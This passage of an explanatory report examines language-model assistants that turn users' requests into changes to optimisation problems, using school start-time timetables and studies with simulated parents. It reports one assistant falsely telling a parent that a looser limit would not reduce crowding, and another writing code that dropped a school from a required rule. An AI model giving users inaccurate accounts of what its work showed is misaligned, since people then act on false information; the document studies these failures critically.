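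The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe had co-written both of Attia's critical papers. NHSBT had also recruited patient partners for its organ advisory groups and changed the rules so that meetings are quorate only when patient partners are present. PSC Support wants the adjustments agreed years ago to take effect before the new system or while it is being developed, because people joining the list in the meantime still depend on the old score.

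## Language models between users and the solver

San Francisco's officials could impose conditions on a timetable by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet, but only conditions the researchers had anticipated. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could remove that limit. The user types a wish or complaint in ordinary language, the language model translates it into a change to the objective or constraints, the solver computes a new plan, and the language model describes the result. If this works, people with no training in optimisation can correct a plan in minutes. But if the translation is wrong, the solver still returns the best plan for the wrong problem, and that plan looks just like a correct answer.

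Two systems from 2023 established the approaches that later ones followed. OptiMUS wrote complete *formulations* (the objective, constraints and parameters, in mathematics and code) from a text description. Microsoft's OptiGuide answered what-if questions about a formulation that experts had already built.

### One complaint and four ways to read it

This example is a small version of the San Francisco problem, using the ten schools and enrolments in *Let's Have a Conversation*. Each school must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and the solver looks for the timetable with the fewest penalty points. A timetable gets three points for every 100 pupils at the busiest start time (a stand-in for the number of buses), plus one point for every minute by which start times change on average across the schools. The best timetable moves Lick Middle School from 8:30 to 9:30. A Lick parent types, "My school's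 start moved too far."

The language model now has to choose an edit. Here are four that fit the sentence, with the timetable the solver would return for each.

| Edit | Lick's start | Pupils at busiest time | Average move | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original timetable) | 9:30 | 1,987 | 16.5 min | Lick, 60 min later |
| Constraint: Lick moves by at most 30 minutes | 8:40 | 2,053 | 19.5 min | Everett, 90 min later |
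| Constraint: no school moves by more than 45 minutes | 7:50 | 2,322 | 14.5 min | Lick, 40 min earlier; Everett, 40 min later |
| Weight: each minute of average move costs three points | 8:40 | 2,565 | 8.5 min | Balboa, 25 min later |
| New objective: ten points for each school that moves by more than 30 minutes, in place of the average | 8:40 | 2,173 | 16.5 min | Everett, 90 min later |

The solver worked correctly every time. The first edit probably gives the parent what she wanted, but it moves Everett Middle School's start from 8:00 to 9:30, and Everett's parents aren't in the conversation. The second edit matches her words and starts her child's school before eight. Changing the weight helps almost everyone, but it adds 578 pupils at the busiest time, which means more buses. It also changes the whole district's priorities because one parent complained about one school.

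*OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting mistakes in machine-written formulations, has categories for several errors of this sort, including turning a preference into a hard constraint, softening a constraint that should be hard, setting the wrong weight and substituting a different objective. For the Lick parent, though, it isn't clear which edit would be the mistake until somebody asks her.

### Testing the conversation with simulated parents

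*Let's Have a Conversation*, by Joshua Drossman, Alexandre Jacquillat and Sébastien Martin, measures how well an assistant built on a language model can find the timetable a user wants. Martin also worked on the Boston and San Francisco timetables. Testing the assistant on people would be slow and hard to repeat, so the researchers had other language models play principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators.

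Each simulated person has a private scoring table. One parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten, gains 0.252 points if the school starts at 7:50 and half that if it starts at 8:40. She gains 0.416 if the average school moves by no more than 11.5 minutes, and 0.332 if fewer than 2,500 pupils start at the busiest time. No timetable gives her all three, so her best achievable total is 0.748, which she gets by accepting 9:30 for Ortega in return for the other two. She must express these preferences as a parent would, without mentioning points. A conversation's score is the value of the best timetable it reached divided by the best value possible for that person, so 1 is a complete success.

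The researchers wrote 109 such tables. They used each one with all four combinations of two ways of speaking, vague or precise, and two kinds of reaction to a proposed timetable. Some simulated people learned only whether a timetable was the best possible for them, while others also learned which of their wishes it met. This gave 436 simulated people, who each talked to eight versions of the assistant, for 3,488 conversations in all.

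The best version of the assistant found a top-scoring timetable for 16.7% of the simulated people when it could reply only once. Telling them to state everything they cared about in their one message raised the figure to 26.3%. A conversation of up to 20 turns raised it to 65.1%.

The design of the assistant mattered too. These figures are for GPT-4.1, the language model in most of the tests.

| What the assistant worked with | Found a best timetable | Average score | Average turns |
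|---|---|---|---|
| Its own code, with no preparation | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Code, a description of the problem and a starting formulation | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| The same, with solver output converted into a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| Four fixed tools in place of code, with the same description and readable timetables | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The four tools let the assistant fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on either district-wide goal, cap either goal, and remove an earlier constraint. They can't break the rule that every school gets exactly one start time, but an assistant that wrote its own code broke it. A simulated principal wanted a later start for Everett, and the assistant offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The principal agreed, and the assistant wrote code that exempted a pre-kindergarten called McCoppin from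 the rule.

With the newer GPT-5, the unprepared chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7%, while that of the version with tools barely changed, at 63.3%. Stronger language models have since been released, so the advantage of careful design may have shrunk further, at least on a problem with only 59,049 possible timetables.

### What simulated parents can't show

The simulated people were instructed not to stop before reaching their best possible total, and a tool told them when they had reached it. A real parent has no such signal. She may settle for the second timetable because she is tired and it is late, or reject the best one because she doesn't trust the district. The closest match to an ordinary parent is perhaps a vague speaker who knows only whether she is fully satisfied. The version with tools succeeded 44.0% of the time for that group, compared with 76.1% for precise speakers who got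 detailed feedback.

The simulated people cared only about things the tools could change. A parent with children at two schools might care about the gap between their start times, but nobody in the study did, and the tools couldn't have added that preference to the objective. An assistant that writes code could have added it, so the comparison may overstate how well the tools perform. Each simulated person also got their own timetable, whereas a district has to choose one for everyone.

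The scoring also doesn't penalise an assistant for telling the user something false. The study prints one full conversation with the Ortega parent as an example of a typical high-quality exchange. At one point, with Ortega starting at 8:40 and 2,565 pupils starting at the busiest time, the parent asks whether a little more change elsewhere would reduce the crowd. The assistant tries limits of 16 and 20 minutes on the average move and gets the same timetable both times, with 2,560 pupils at the busiest time and an average move of 14.5 minutes. It tells her that allowing up to 20 minutes doesn't reduce the crowd further.

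The study's own enrolment figures contradict this. If Lick and Balboa start at 7:50 and Galileo High School at 8:40, with Ortega still at 8:40, the busiest time has 2,406 pupils and the average move is 17.5 minutes. The assistant's timetable moved a school with only five pupils, which reduced the peak by five. The solver was probably still minimising a weighted sum of crowding and change, which was not what the parent had asked for. Once the peak was just below its old level, reducing it further would have added more to the sum through change than it removed through crowding.

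The conversation still scored 1 because another timetable was better according to this parent's private table, and she found it two turns later. A parent who cared more about crowding would have given up a good option because of a false statement, and neither she nor the solver would have detected the error.

### Formulations that run and are wrong

In the school study, experts supplied the starting formulation for all but the unprepared chatbot. Errors are more common when a language model writes the whole formulation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that pure coding errors make up 21–31% of failures. Sending error messages back to the language model, the usual method, can fix only those, because in the other failures the program runs without error messages but solves the wrong problem.

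The most extreme result in the survey comes from a test on retail problems that combine many requirements. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a formulation the solver could solve 91.1% of the time, but a correct one only 0.5% of the time. *ReLoop* (2026) introduced the test and describes a method for catching such errors. With the strongest language model tested, the method raised the share of programs that ran from 72.1% to 100%, but the share that were correct only from 22.6% to 31.1%.

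Accuracy depends heavily on the problems. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, cite earlier work in which one language model was right about 85% of the time on textbook-style exercises but only 38% of the time on industrial problems. The types of mistake also vary between models. *FrontierOR* (2026) classified the mistakes recent models made on large problems. Wrongly specified constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors, while programming mistakes were the largest for the newer Claude Fable 5, at 32.0%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how often either model was wrong. But a shift towards programming mistakes would make errors easier to notice, since a mistake such as an undefined variable usually stops the program.

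Many published accuracy figures are unreliable because the answer keys contain mistakes. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) estimates that at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt, an early and widely used test set, are faulty, as are at least 54% of those in IndustryOR, a harder one. A correct formulation can therefore fail the test. A wrong one can also pass, since most tests compare only the final objective value, and different sets of constraints can lead to the same value. In the school example, a formulation that omitted the limit on Lick's move would give the same answer as a correct one whenever the best timetable did not move Lick.

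A language model usually writes out the mathematics first and then the code. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two described the same problem, as well as whether the final answer was correct. Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, the two matched in 43.2% of cases. Automatic repair raised this to 88.2%, but the share in which they matched and the final answer was also correct rose much less, from 25.2% to 40.2%. Code that agrees with the mathematics is still wrong if both leave out the same requirement.

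A comparison with the user's description also cannot reveal something the user never wrote. For example, a perfect translation of Boston's stated goals would still have left out disruption. *TACIT* (2026) points out that such omissions become visible only through the system's decisions, and that the missing rule is hard to work out from complaints about a plan.

### The evidence from Microsoft's planners

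Real operators have used a narrower version of the technology. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Microsoft, where an optimisation system decides which servers to send to which data centres and when. The planners who check the results know the business but usually not the mathematics, so they used to need several exchanges with engineers, which could take days, to answer questions such as why a shipment was late or what it would cost to install the servers a week earlier.

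Planners can now type such questions, and the language model turns each one into a small change to the existing formulation. The solver then computes a second plan, and the planner sees how it compares with the first. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report answers within minutes and accuracy of around 90%, and they estimate that this saved planners 23% of the time they spent investigating these decisions.

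This is encouraging, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the chapter describes no comparison group. At 90% accuracy, a planner who asks 20 questions should also expect about two wrong answers. Microsoft reduces the risk by telling planners which types of question the system supports and by using the second plan only for comparison. A misread question therefore produces a misleading cost estimate, which is less serious than a misread complaint that changes the timetable of ten schools.

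Simchi-Levi and colleagues don't claim that the method extends to complete formulations. They write that the technology could handle simple supply chains but couldn't yet reliably model a complex industrial one, and that no tools existed to validate a whole machine-written formulation. Several groups have since tried to build such tools.

### Checks on the translation

The simplest check is to tell the user what has changed. The school assistant's instructions require it to state any new limit in words, for example that it has capped the average move at 18 minutes. This would have helped the Lick parent, who could easily have said whether she meant her own school or every school. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) gives some evidence that restating also helps automated checking. It has a language model describe the finished formulation in structural terms, then checks that description against the original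 problem. Its accuracy falls significantly without this step.

It is weaker evidence about people. The assistant that dropped McCoppin from the timetable had plainly proposed leaving some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed. A user who doesn't know which rules are essential can't tell whether a change is harmless or disastrous, however clearly the assistant describes it.

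Another approach is to ask the user before solving. *SAILOR* (2026) identifies numbers that the language model had to guess and asks about the ones that matter most. This brought the final answer closer to the correct one in every set of problems tested. But the users were simulated, and their replies were more informative than most people's would be. Correcting a number also doesn't help if the formulation has the wrong structure.

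People may find concrete cases easier to judge than rules. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to generate such cases. In one example, a faulty formulation divides a storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so stock can't exceed 20. The solver produces a plan with 21 units in storage, which the formulation forbids. A language model given only the original description labels 21 units as acceptable, and the disagreement exposes the error. The method improved accuracy on four sets of problems. A parent could also answer this kind of question, such as whether Everett could start at 9:30 so that Lick could start at 8:40, without knowing what a constraint is.

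Asking that question also shows her what got worse, which the usual summary may not show. After each change, the school assistant reports the number of pupils at the busiest time and the average move. In the invented example, limiting Lick's move raises the average by only three minutes, from 16.5 to 19.5. A parent could reasonably accept that, but she might not if she saw that Everett had moved by an hour and a half. Listing the schools that lost most from an edit would take almost no computation. The study included the district-wide totals in every version of the conversation with tools, so it doesn't show how much the totals help or whether such a list would help more.

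Li and Hai's method needs no user. It changes the numbers in a problem and checks whether the answer moves in a direction that any correct formulation would allow. For instance, if a district's buses gain seats, the minimum number of buses needed can't rise. In their tests, the method raised no false alarms on correct formulations and caught 56.1% of the core errors that the researchers introduced. It also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the final value unchanged, which can't be found by comparing that value with an answer key.

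The method's guarantee depends on knowing what each number in the description means, which a language model has to work out. When Li and Hai examined formulations that their method had flagged even though the final value was right, only 23.2% of the flags pointed to genuine structural faults. The tests also miss some constraints because they never affect the plan at the values tried. All four edits to the Lick timetable would probably pass, since each correctly formulates a different wish.

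The last proposal is to keep a record of the edits. The school assistant's tools return a summary of the current formulation after every change, and one of them can undo an earlier constraint. *ParetoChat* (2026), a similar assistant for problems with several goals, lets users save or reject plans and ask for a summary of the session. *COOPA* (2026) makes a traceable record one of its design requirements, because a program can run without errors even when its formulation is wrong. This argument is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how many mistakes a record would catch.

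A record would be most useful to people who weren't in the conversation. Everett's principal sees only that her school now starts at 9:30. If the record links that change to a limit on Lick's move, and the limit to one parent's sentence, she can ask the district whether the parent meant it that way and whether Everett's start time should change because of it. Without the record, she would have to object to a timetable that the solver correctly reports as optimal.
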